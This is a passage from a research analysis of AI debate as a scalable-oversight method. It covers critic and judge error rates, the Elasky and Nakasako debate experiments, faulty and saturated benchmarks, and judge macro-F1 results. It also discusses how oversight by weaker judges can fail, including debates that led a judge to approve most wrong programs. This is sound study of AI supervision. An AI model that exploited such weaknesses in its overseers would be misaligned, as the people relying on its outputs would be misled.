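| Accuracy from always giving the commoner verdict | 84% | 54% | 94% |
| Accuracy from following the critic | 88.4% | 84.6% | 41.8% |
| Probability that the answer is wrong after an objection | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Probability that the answer is right if the critic agrees | 96% | 79% | 7% |

Following the weaker critic would be a serious mistake, because the judge would accept more than half of the wrong answers. A judge who knew these rates would reject every answer regardless of what the critic did.

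The critic's weakness isn't the only problem. Even the original critic would give an accuracy of only 80.6% on such a hard task, since its agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 6% to just 22%. In general, let d be the share of wrong answers the critic objects to and f the share of right ones. Following the critic beats always giving the same verdict only if

(1 − d) / (2 − d − f) < a < d / (d + f).

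The proposer's accuracy must lie between 18% and 89% for the original critic, and between 46% and 57% for the weaker one.

These calculations use only the critic's decision to agree or object. If the judge could also use the critic's argument to recognise every false objection, accuracy would rise from 88.4% to 96.8% on the easier task and from 84.6% to 89.2% on the harder one. On the easier task, checking the argument would therefore improve accuracy more than the objection itself does.

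### How good are real critics?

The invented critic is fairly close to the better critics that Elasky and colleagues used. The rates below are calculated from their published counts. The last column shows how much accuracy a judge would gain by following the critic instead of accepting every answer.

| Critic | Task | Proposer right | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Gain from following it |
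|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 62% | 78% | 1% | 28 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 60% | 49% | 3% | 18 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 74% | 73% | 5% | 16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 68% | 47% | 4% | 12 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65% | 63% | 16% | 11 points |

Each critic was the same model as the proposer, so a model can detect many of the mistakes made by a copy of itself. One reason may be that checking a finished answer is easier than producing one. Another may be that a critic that also fails to solve the puzzle gets a different wrong answer, and the mismatch suggests that the proposer made a mistake. Real critics also raised fewer false alarms than the invented one in four of the five cases, which makes them useful on easier tasks. If Qwen3.5-122B kept the same rates, following its criticism would help the judge until the proposer was right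 about 94% of the time.

However, all five critics worked on tasks that the proposer solved 60% to 74% of the time, so their results don't show how critics' error rates change on much harder tasks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) addresses this by dividing problems into four groups by difficulty. When problems were harder, the models checking the answers rejected more right ones but didn't consistently catch fewer wrong ones. The checking model often worked out its own answer for comparison, and that answer was wrong more often on hard problems.

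This supports the rise in false alarms in the 6% example, but not the fall in the share of wrong answers that the critic catches. The example doesn't depend on that fall, because a critic that still caught 80% of wrong answers but objected to 30% of right ones would give an accuracy of 79.4%, far below the 94% from rejecting every answer.

### Why the benefit should peak in the middle

If the critic's error rates are the same at every difficulty, the gain from following it is largest when half the answers are right. The gain is then half the critic's Youden's J, which is 35 percentage points for the original critic and 5 for the weaker one. If the critic gets worse as tasks get harder, the gain can peak on easier tasks. With two proposers, the share of split rounds also peaks when each is right half the time, if r stays the same.

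The prediction assumes that, without debate, the judge would give the same verdict every time. A real judge has some skill of its own, so the benefit of debate depends on how that skill changes with difficulty compared with the critic's. If the judge can check easy answers but not hard ones, debate may help most on tasks somewhat harder than the formula suggests. Errors that the critic and judge share would reduce the benefit at any difficulty.

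It also assumes that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse, a critic that catches a few rare mistakes may be useful even when the proposer is right 95% of the time. On very hard tasks, a critic might also help a developer choose promising answers to examine more closely if its agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 6% to 22%, even though rejection is still the best single verdict.

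Finally, the peak depends on measuring plain accuracy. The original critic's balanced accuracy is 85% on both easy and hard tasks. Training rewards have to separate good answers from bad ones, so a critic could be equally informative for training at both levels of difficulty, even though it adds 4 points of accuracy at one and 31 at the other.

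## What happened when the same debates were run on an easier and a harder benchmark?

If debate helps a judge most when debaters are right about half the time, the same debates should help more on a moderately hard benchmark than on an easy one. Experiments that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026 come close to testing this. Debate did badly on the easier benchmark. On the harder one, it improved when the debaters could choose their best speeches, but it still did no better than showing the judge the answers alone.

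### The experiment

The easier benchmark was BigCodeBench+, a repaired version of a widely used set of Python exercises. The solver writes a function for each exercise, and automatic tests check whether it is correct. The harder benchmark was ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule and has to produce an output grid that follows the same rule.

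GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of OpenAI's larger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both copies of GPT-5-mini answered correctly in 82% of coding rounds and 44% of puzzle rounds, compared with 67% and 6% for Qwen3-8B. The puzzles, which were the harder benchmark, were therefore moderately difficult for GPT-5-mini and close to impossible for Qwen3-8B.

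Each judge worked in seven formats.

| Format | What the judge sees besides the question |
|---|---|
| Two-proposer debate | Two answers, and speeches in which the proposers can respond to each other |
| One-proposer debate | One answer, and speeches by its proposer and a critic |
| Two-proposer consultancy | Two answers, each with a separate defence |
| One-proposer consultancy | One answer and its defence |
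| Two answers only | Two answers, no speeches |
| One answer only | One answer, no speeches |
| Direct answering | Nothing |

The answers were followed by two rounds of simultaneous speeches. Participants did not have to defend assigned positions, and a judge with two answers could approve both, either or neither. In half of the debates and consultancies, each speaker wrote four versions of each speech and a scorer kept the best one. The answers stayed the same, so this selection could change only how well the participants argued.

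There were 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy, one for each combination of benchmark (two), pair of models (two), number of proposers (one or two), and number of versions of each speech (one or four).

### Mostly negative results

Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons and more accurate in one. The other four were ties. The two-proposer format did worst, with significantly lower accuracy in six of its eight comparisons and no detectable difference in the other two.

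Judges who saw only the answers, without any speeches, did at least as well as judges who read debates. On the coding tasks, they significantly outperformed judges who read either kind of debate (p < 0.001). On the puzzles, they matched whichever debate or consultancy format did best. Elasky and Nakasako conclude that any improvement over direct answering came from seeing a stronger model's answer, not from the arguments about it.

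The arguments did have an effect, however. Compared with the verdicts that judges gave from two answers alone, two-proposer consultancy changed only 4.6% of verdicts. Two-proposer debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Even if every other change was an improvement, debate lowered accuracy by

0.21 × (0.76 − 0.24) = 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points. This counts against one of the explanations that Elasky and Nakasako consider, which is that the judge may largely ignore what the debaters say. A judge who ignored the debate would not change a fifth of its verdicts, although it might be reacting to the fact that there was a debate and not to the arguments in it.

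### Two wrong programs, both approved

The largest failure occurred in coding rounds where two copies of GPT-5-mini debated. The judge, GPT-5-nano, approved 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the answers, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Most of the difference between consultancy and debate came from rounds where both answers were wrong. In those rounds, the judge's verdicts were correct 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% of the time after debate.

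Rounds in which every available answer is wrong are fairly rare on an easy benchmark. The published accuracy figures imply that they made up about 14% of the coding rounds, so a 51-point gap in them would lower debate's overall accuracy by about 7 points. But a supervisor most needs a warning in these rounds, so the average understates how serious the failure would be.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. Consultancy has no such exchange, so the judge keeps more of its initial scepticism.

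The numbers fit only part of this account. When both programs are wrong, a judge who believes that exactly one is right will approve one and reject the other, for a false positive rate of 50%. A rate of 90% requires the judge to approve both programs in at least about four fifths of these rounds, assuming that the rate counts each wrong program separately and that nearly all wrong programs came from rounds where both were wrong. Elasky and Nakasako also report preliminary signs that judges are biased towards calling both answers correct, which fits the figures better.

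The rules may have encouraged this, because both debaters could win and neither had to attack the other's program. The debaters were also copies of one model, so they may have made the same mistake and then agreed that both programs were correct. Elasky and colleagues later abandoned two-proposer debate because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge assesses each one only on its final answer.

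A bias towards approving both answers can't explain all of debate's poor results. Only eight of the 16 comparisons had two proposers, so at least three of debate's 11 defeats were in comparisons with a single answer and a critic.

### Were the programs really wrong?

By May 2026, Elasky and colleagues had a different explanation for the 90% figure. In an appendix to their later paper, they attribute it to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions rather than to any inherent weakness of adversarial debate. This conflicts with the February account that the judge was too credulous.

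Some valid programs failed the benchmark's tests. One exercise specified a series with one entry for each day between two dates, including both dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. Again the judge approved both programs, and the benchmark counted the approvals as two false positives.

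Such faults are concentrated in both-wrong rounds, because a test that rejects every valid program makes both proposers look wrong. If 14% of rounds are both-wrong and 5% of the exercises have such a test, mislabelled exercises could make up more than a third of the both-wrong rounds, even though the benchmark is 95% accurate overall. The exercises used in the February experiments had already been repaired once, but a later review flagged many more faults than the first.

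Every format used the same tests, so faulty tests can't explain the gap between formats by themselves. They could produce the gap only if debate helped the judge recognise valid programs that it wrongly rejected after consultancy. That is possible, and it would mean part of debate's worst result was actually a success. But the figures would be the same if the judge approved any program after a lively debate, whether or not the program was valid.

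Elasky and colleagues also argue that a critic can exploit a broken test by truthfully predicting that a valid program will fail it. This might well happen, but the judge would then reject the program, in agreement with the faulty label. That would lower the measured false positive rate, so it doesn't help explain a rate of 90%.

Settling the matter would require relabeling the both-wrong rounds and recounting the verdicts. Until then, the safe conclusion is that debate made this judge far more willing to approve programs that failed their tests, though it is unknown how many of those programs were actually wrong.

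When debaters examined each other's programs, their disagreements often exposed an ambiguity in the exercise or a fault in its tests, and did so more often than consultancy. The scores leave out this information, but it would be useful to the benchmark's maintainers even if the judge's verdict counted as an error.

### Choosing the best of four speeches

Debate's only win came on the puzzles, in the one-proposer format, with GPT-5-mini choosing the best of four speeches.

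| Verdict accuracy on puzzles, one proposer | One speech | Best of four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% | +7.5 |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 |

Selection therefore helped debate by 10.5 points more than it helped consultancy (p < 0.001). With the Qwen models the difference was 8.8 points (p < 0.001). On the coding tasks, selection helped consultancy more, by 1.9 points with the GPT-5 models and 2.3 with Qwen, and both differences were also significant. None of the four two-proposer comparisons showed a significant difference.

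The improvement on the puzzles came from fewer false positives, which are wrong answers that GPT-5-nano approved. After selection, its false positive rate fell by 14.7 percentage points in debates but hardly changed in consultancy. A little over half of the answers were wrong, so this drop raises accuracy by about 8 points, enough to account for the whole gain.

Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with stories the judge couldn't read, but in that setup a better debater could help by quoting better passages. GPT-5-nano could see the whole puzzle, so the selected speeches must have helped in some other way, perhaps by pointing out an example grid that the proposed rule didn't fit.

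The result is promising but limited. Debate finished 5.1 points ahead of consultancy, with a reported p-value below 0.01. Holm's procedure for 16 comparisons has a strictest threshold of about 0.003, so this lead may not be statistically significant after correction. The evidence is stronger for a difference in how much the two formats gained. But consultancy did best without selection, and when each format is used at its best, the gap is only 2.1 points (80.1% versus 78.0%).

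Judges who saw only the answers did as well on the puzzles as judges in the best format. Selection seems to have removed a disadvantage that the debate had created, which isn't evidence that the judge learned more from the speeches than from the answer.

Elasky and Nakasako acknowledge that it is also a loose imitation of training, because training could improve the answers as well as the speeches. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tried a version that also selects among answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. The group then estimated how often the proposer would be right if it kept the solutions the judge preferred.

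On ARC-AGI puzzles, selecting solutions in this way raised proposer accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. With a critic, proposer accuracy was almost the same whether or not the most effective critiques were selected. This doesn't support the idea that better-chosen criticism is what helps on puzzles, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because the main experiment had only 28 problems across three benchmarks and measured the proposer's accuracy, while Elasky and Nakasako measured the judge's.

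### The hardest questions

Elasky and Nakasako also grouped the questions by difficulty. On the hardest ones, where the debaters mostly failed, "answer accuracy" was 18.4 percentage points higher with one-proposer debate than with consultancy (p < 0.001). They suggest that the critic forces the proposer to deal with possible flaws. On easy and medium questions, answer accuracy was higher with consultancy.

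Their post doesn't define answer accuracy, and what the result means depends on the definition. If accuracy is the share of proposers' answers that are right, the critic's arguments can't have caused the gain, because the proposer fixed its answer before the speeches began. The gain would have to come from which answers the model happened to produce in each format, or from how the questions were grouped. If accuracy is the share of *approved* answers that are right, a critic could raise it by persuading the judge to approve fewer answers.

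That second reading would also explain why verdict accuracy moved in the opposite direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 100 answers to hard questions are right. A judge who approves 40 answers, 25 of them right, makes 20 errors, having wrongly approved 15 answers and wrongly rejected 5. A stricter judge who approves only 10, 8 of them right, makes 24 errors, having wrongly approved 2 and wrongly rejected 22. The share of approved answers that are right rises from 62.5% to 80%, while verdict accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

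Consultancy had higher verdict accuracy than debate at every level of difficulty. Since verdict accuracy measures whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, the 18.4-point gain at best suggests that debate changed which answers the judge accepted.

### Did the harder benchmark produce more disagreement?

Elasky and Nakasako say results were better on puzzles because harder tasks produce genuine disagreement, which the judge can use. Their published figures cast doubt on this, at least for two-proposer debate. Taken at face value, GPT-5-mini's accuracy and the share of rounds in which both proposers were right imply that few rounds on either benchmark had exactly one correct proposer.

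| Share of two-proposer rounds | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 82% | 44% |
| Split | about 4% | 0–8% |
| Both wrong | about 14% | 48–56% |

On this reading, the harder benchmark mainly replaced rounds in which both proposers were right with rounds in which both were wrong. Debate had failed on coding when both proposers were wrong.

Both sets of figures might instead be loose descriptions of a single proposer's average accuracy, since they are so close (84% and 82% on coding). In that case the share of split rounds is unknown. If the proposers' successes were unrelated, about 30% of coding rounds and 49% of puzzle rounds would be split, as the explanation requires. The post doesn't give a direct count of split rounds, so the question remains unsettled.

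Debaters can also disagree when both are wrong. A judge can tell more easily that something is wrong from two different wrong grids than from two different wrong programs, so these rounds may mislead the judge less on puzzles than on coding. However, Elasky and Nakasako don't report the judge's accuracy in these rounds separately for puzzles.

Split rounds are irrelevant to debate's one win, which came in the format with a single proposer. In that format, disagreement is useful when the critic objects to a wrong answer. Testing the explanation would require knowing how often the critic objected to right and wrong answers on each benchmark, which the post doesn't report.

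The Qwen results give some indirect evidence that the usefulness of selection on the puzzles doesn't depend much on how often the debaters solved them. Both Qwen3-8B proposers were right in only 6% of puzzle rounds, yet debate still had an 8.8-point advantage in selection, nearly as large as with GPT-5-mini. A middling success rate can therefore hardly explain why selection was useful there.

### Other differences between the benchmarks

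A simpler explanation is that there was less room for improvement on coding. GPT-5-mini's programs were wrong only about 16% of the time, so a 14.7-point drop in false positives would raise verdict accuracy by just 2.4 points on coding, compared with about 8 on puzzles. Elasky and Nakasako say that the coding benchmark left little room for any format to stand out. This can explain why a gain would be smaller on coding, but not why selection there favoured consultancy, or why consultancy got worse on the puzzles, where it had just as much room to improve.

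Elasky and Nakasako also suggest that debate speeches vary more in quality than consultancy speeches, which would make selecting the best speech more useful in debate. If the scores of the candidate speeches follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so doubling the spread doubles the gain in score. This explanation is plausible and easy to check by comparing the spread of scores in each format, but the post doesn't include that comparison. The explanation also needs a further assumption to account for the coding results, such as that critiques of programs vary less than critiques of grids, or that the scorer is worse at recognising a good argument about code.

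Finally, the two benchmarks test different skills. The judge can check an objection to a puzzle answer by comparing the proposed rule with the example grids, but checking an objection to a program may require tracing many lines of code and guessing what the hidden tests require. A grid is labelled correct if it matches the solution, whereas a program can satisfy the exercise and still be labelled wrong because it fails a bad test. In that case, better arguments for the program would lower the judge's measured accuracy.

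Comparing easy and hard questions of the same type would remove most of these differences. The closest the February experiments came to this was grouping questions by difficulty, and consultancy had the highest verdict accuracy in every group. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain why debate did better on the puzzles. The type of task and the quality of the labels are at least as likely to explain it, and the same team's later successes came after it had replaced both benchmarks.

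## Which benchmarks are still hard and accurate enough for a test?

A benchmark can test debate only if the debater gets a fair number of tasks wrong and the labels reliably show which ones. By late 2026, the strongest models make too few mistakes on most of the benchmarks used in debate experiments to measure much, though smaller models still make enough.

### How saturation hides an effect

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score close to the highest score its labels allow. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and 5% of its labels mark right answers as wrong. A model answers 96% of the tasks correctly, and the faulty labels are spread evenly across the tasks it gets right and wrong. The benchmark then records 88 errors, made up of the model's 40 wrong answers and 48 of its 960 right answers, so faulty labels cause more than half of the recorded errors.

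Now suppose the judge approves 60% of wrong answers without debate and 30% with it, about the same drop as in the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues. Suppose also that the judge approves every right answer in both cases. The table compares this benchmark with a harder one that has the same rate of faulty labels.

| | Model right on 96% | Model right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the labels reject | 48 | 30 |
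| Wrong answers | 40 | 400 |
| Share of recorded errors due to faulty labels | 55% | 7% |
| Measured false positive rate of a perfect judge | 55% | 7% |
| Measured fall in the false positive rate with debate | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gain in verdict accuracy with debate | 1.2 points | 12 points |

On the easy benchmark, debate corrects only 12 verdicts out of 1,000, and real judges also change some verdicts for no good reason. If 26 verdicts improved and 14 got worse, the net gain would still be 12, but an exact sign test would give a p-value of about 0.08. A large effect of debate on wrong answers would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

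A 5% rate of faulty labels is realistic. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports faults in 5.1% of 4,308 English questions. The rate ranges from 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems to 13.4% in Web Questions, where the right answer can change over time. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected 8.4% of the validation labels in FOLIO, a logic dataset.

The faults make up a much larger share of the recorded errors. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to review the answers that the official scoring of ST-VQA, a set of questions about text in images, had marked wrong. Between 28% and 48% of these answers were acceptable, depending on which model had given them.

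Labels can also be too lenient. For instance, a faulty program may be labeled correct because it passes weak tests. A critic who finds the fault and a judge who rejects the program would then both count as mistaken.

### Choosing datasets in 2026

Elasky and colleagues went through many datasets before settling on the ones they used. Their models had already saturated four:

- ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles
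- Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying
- HumanEval+, short Python exercises with extra tests
- the first ARC-AGI.

The programming benchmarks BigCodeBench and APPS and the competition mathematics benchmark OMNI-Math were dropped because too many of their labels were wrong. CodeContests+, ARC-AGI-2 and three sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems were kept, but the labels of one of the mathematics sets, AnswerBench-IMO, had to be substantially corrected first.

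Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the model. GPT-5-mini solved fewer than half of the ARC-AGI puzzles in the February experiments, but a few months later the team was working with stronger models and listed ARC-AGI as saturated.

### Repairing BigCodeBench

In their first review of BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. Judges' measured verdict accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher on the repaired version. That difference is larger than debate's advantage over consultancy in any of the team's later experiments, so a difference in label quality could easily hide the effect such an experiment is meant to measure.

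The second review used debates to look for faults.

1. Two debaters wrote programs for each task and argued about them. The team kept the programs, the arguments and the test results.
2. A language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, read this record along with the task description, the tests and the reference solution. It decided whether the task was fair and suggested repairs.
3. Clear cases went through automatically, and the rest received individual review by models or people.
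4. The team accepted a new test only if the reference solution passed it.

This review flagged 646 tasks, or 57%. A check of the remaining tasks found 122 more to improve, mostly because a trivial program could pass their tests. Elasky and colleagues changed 768 tasks, left 368 unchanged and excluded four that they could not repair without changing the problem.

Debates expose such faults because they put two readings of a task side by side. One task asked for a chart of several products' monthly sales, with shading to show variability. One debater shaded a band around each product's line, and the other drew a single band for all of them. The description allowed both, but the tests required one band per product. They also rejected valid charts because of how the plotting library stored the positions of the month marks. In another task, the function had to read a constant called DATA that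 the test file never defined, so programs that followed the description crashed. One debater had defined its own copy to be safe, and the tests rejected that program too.

The review independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported, which gives the repairs some outside support. But the team directly checked the reviewing model on only five debates, and running the reference solution can't catch a misreading that the solution shares with the tests. Because the review started from debates, it probably removed more of the faults that hurt debate than of those that hurt consultancy, so a later comparison on the repaired tasks could be biased toward debate. This doesn't affect the team's positive results, which come from other datasets.

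Other ways of finding faulty labels have their own gaps. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a set of questions about long documents by checking those that one system answered confidently but got no credit for. This method is efficient, but it leaves the overall error rate unknown. It also misses labels that wrongly gave the system credit, so the corrections tend to raise that system's score. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab look for unusual patterns in many models' responses to a question. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions they ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

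### Harder tasks

The most obvious remedy is to use harder tasks, such as ARC-AGI-2 or CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with improved tests. Both have fairly trustworthy labels. But hard sets tend to be small, and an easier set and a harder one often differ in other ways besides difficulty, as the two February benchmarks do.

In Olympiad mathematics, grading only the final answer can miss a poor review by the critic. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates, about a sequences problem, the proposer got the right final number, but the critic had accepted the key step without checking it. In another, about sharing out sweets among 25 students, the critic checked the arithmetic but not the proposer's interpretation of the question, and confirmed a wrong answer. A label that covers only the final answer gives the critic full credit in the first debate, even though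 its review was poor in both.

Grading whole proofs would address this, but the grader's mistakes would then become label errors. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad combinatorics problems, uses a model to grade proofs. In a manual check of 50 of the model's decisions, 45 were fully accepted. Some of the other five may have been borderline, but a disagreement rate of about 10% is twice the rate of faulty labels in the worked example.

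### Keeping only the useful questions

Experimenters can also take an easy benchmark and keep only the tasks that a model passes only some of the time. This takes little work and gives the judge more wrong answers to catch. It also removes tasks whose tests reject every valid answer, because the model never passes those. Ambiguous tasks are more likely to remain, since whether the model passes may depend on which reading it chooses. If the experimenters instead kept every task the model had failed once, 48 of the 88 tasks left in the worked example would have faulty labels.

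Selecting harder tasks also changes what the result measures. Suppose the experimenters could cut the 1,000 tasks to 100 that included all 40 wrong answers. Debate would still correct 12 verdicts, but its gain would be 12 percentage points instead of 1.2. The larger figure fairly describes debate on questions this model often gets wrong, but it greatly overstates debate's benefit on the original benchmark. Another model may get most of the selected questions right, or fail them for different reasons.

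In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only questions on which two expert models disagreed and one of them was right. The questions came from GPQA, the similar but broader SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. In the debates, each model had to defend its initial answer. In the paper's proposed alternative, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and were allowed to change their answers. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after debate and 62.1% after the alternative.

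Every question in this experiment is a split round, where one model is right and the other is wrong, so it is a good test of whether a judge can pick the right answer. Debate did no better than a coin toss. The experiment doesn't include questions that both models got wrong, which is where debate did worst in the February experiments. A supervisor also couldn't select questions this way in practice, because doing so requires knowing that one of the answers is right.

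### Weaker models

Using a weaker debater produces wrong answers without changing the benchmark. But the critic is usually a copy of the debater, so it gets weaker too. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate did not measurably improve any verdicts on programs with the smallest pair, but it helped a lot with a larger pair from the same family. Someone who had tested only the small pair could have concluded that debate doesn't work on programs. Weakening the models is therefore most useful when the experiment includes several model sizes and shows a trend.

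### Solutions with known flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) supplies the wrong answers, so their number doesn't depend on how good the debater is. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. For most of the flawed solutions, experts marked where the error was or described it, so experimenters can check whether a critic found the real flaw or persuaded the judge with a false one.

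A model can correctly call a solution flawed without knowing why. On questions from GPQA, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of them, and a human expert in 26%. The low human score suggests that some of the labels are debatable.

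Recchia and colleagues warn that flaws introduced on purpose may differ from those a deceptive or debate-trained model would produce. A proposer in such an experiment would also have to defend a solution it didn't write, which is the same problem as in assigned consultancy. The best of the 2024 and 2025 models tested already matched or beat the human experts on most of the datasets, so the collection is now better suited to testing weak judges and critics than to challenging the strongest models.

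### Where models stood in late 2026

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, lists scores up to 20 November in *Results* (2026). Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) gives scores on more than 1,000 competitive programming problems.

| Benchmark | Best score | Some models with more headroom |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2, 95.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 83.9%; Claude Haiku 5.5, 61.3%; Inkling 2 Mini, 49.3% |
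| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2, 100% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 72.4%; Gemini 3.8 Flash, 35.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Fable 5.1, 90.5% | GPT-5 Nano, 70.2%; Claude Haiku 4.5, 41.2% |

ARC-AGI-2 is now too easy to test debate between the best models, because a model that scores 95.8% would get only about five of 120 puzzles wrong. It can still be used to test smaller models, for example with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the debater and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge. But Sonnet would get only about 19 of 120 puzzles wrong, so it would take roughly 1,600 puzzles to get as many wrong answers as in the programming experiment.

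Moving to the next benchmark in the series gains little time. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 in early July to 30% with Claude Opus 5, and then to almost 100% with GPT-6 Astra in early September. The software around the model can greatly affect these scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with a version that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning. Experimenters could use the standard version to keep the test hard, but the model's mistakes would then come partly from losing its earlier reasoning. The tasks are also interactive, so a judge would have to assess a long series of moves instead of one answer. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-style problems.

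Vals AI has stopped running LiveCodeBench on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated, although the best score is only about 90%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a way to check this. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are near its apparent ceiling and their scores can't be told apart statistically. Their index is

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²),

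where Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of that gap. On LiveCodeBench the gap is 1.9 points. The paper calculates the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This gives an S of about 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With all 1,000 questions counted, S would be only about 0.15, so the exact value means little on its own, though the paper found that benchmarks keep roughly the same order either way.

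By this measure, 29 of 60 popular benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated and expert-written ones took longer to get there, while keeping the test questions private made little difference. But the index measures whether a benchmark can rank the top models, and a debate experiment only needs wrong answers from one model. The best model would still get about 95 of every 1,000 LiveCodeBench problems wrong, though an unknown number of those errors would be due to faulty tests. Vals AI notes that models do almost perfectly on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and struggle on the hard ones, so the hard ones are worth keeping.

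CodeContests+ is probably harder than LiveCodeBench. The debater gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the problems that Elasky and colleagues sampled from CodeContests+, compared with 83% of LiveCodeBench. The smaller gpt-oss-20B solved 59% and 80% respectively. The test conditions differed, but the gap is large for both models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* was harder still in 2025, when the best model solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones. Models have improved too much since then for those figures to show how hard it is now.

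Olympiad problems can no longer be assumed to be hard enough for strong models. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, describes testing DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The final-answer problem sets that Elasky and colleagues used may still suit models like theirs, but experimenters would have to measure solve rates again for newer models.

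### Tasks that can be scored and tasks that matter

Tasks with automatic checks have the best labels, but they are also where developers need debate least. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results will apply to tasks like designing experiments or choosing research directions. A debater can show that a program is wrong by giving an input that makes it fail, but an objection to a research plan may depend on how much weight to give a risk.

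A rubric, a list of specific things that good work must contain, offers a compromise. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a benchmark of 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files. An AI agent must review a client's records, notice issues the client may have missed and prepare the work. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time, so the benchmark is far from saturated, though Surge AI sells training data and has an interest in showing that models still have much to learn.

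Pass or fail would be a poor label for a debate experiment here, because a judge that rejected everything would be right 89% of the time. Asking the judge about each rubric item would probably produce a more even mix of passes and failures, and it would show which objections the judge could check. The experimenters would also have to decide how much of the client's file the judge can read. Each assignment has about 36 files, so a judge that reads only the finished work would again be in a hidden-evidence setting, where debate might help merely by quoting the right document.

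## What must the critic and the judge be able to do?

Elasky and colleagues replaced both of their February benchmarks and, in May 2026, compared debate with consultancy on five pairs of models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts with three pairs and made no measurable difference with the other two. They explain that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In June they added three pairs on olympiad-style mathematics.

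### Results for eight pairs

The debates had the same format as the one about "Construct a tree". A shorter format gave the judge only the answer and the critic's opening, which contains its stance and reasoning. The proposers' answers were the same in every format, except for some in the Gemini pair's consultancy run. The last four columns give the judge's macro-F1.

| Task | Debater, judge | Solve rates | Debate | Critic's opening only | Consultancy | Answer only |
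|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
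| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | – | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | – | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | – | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

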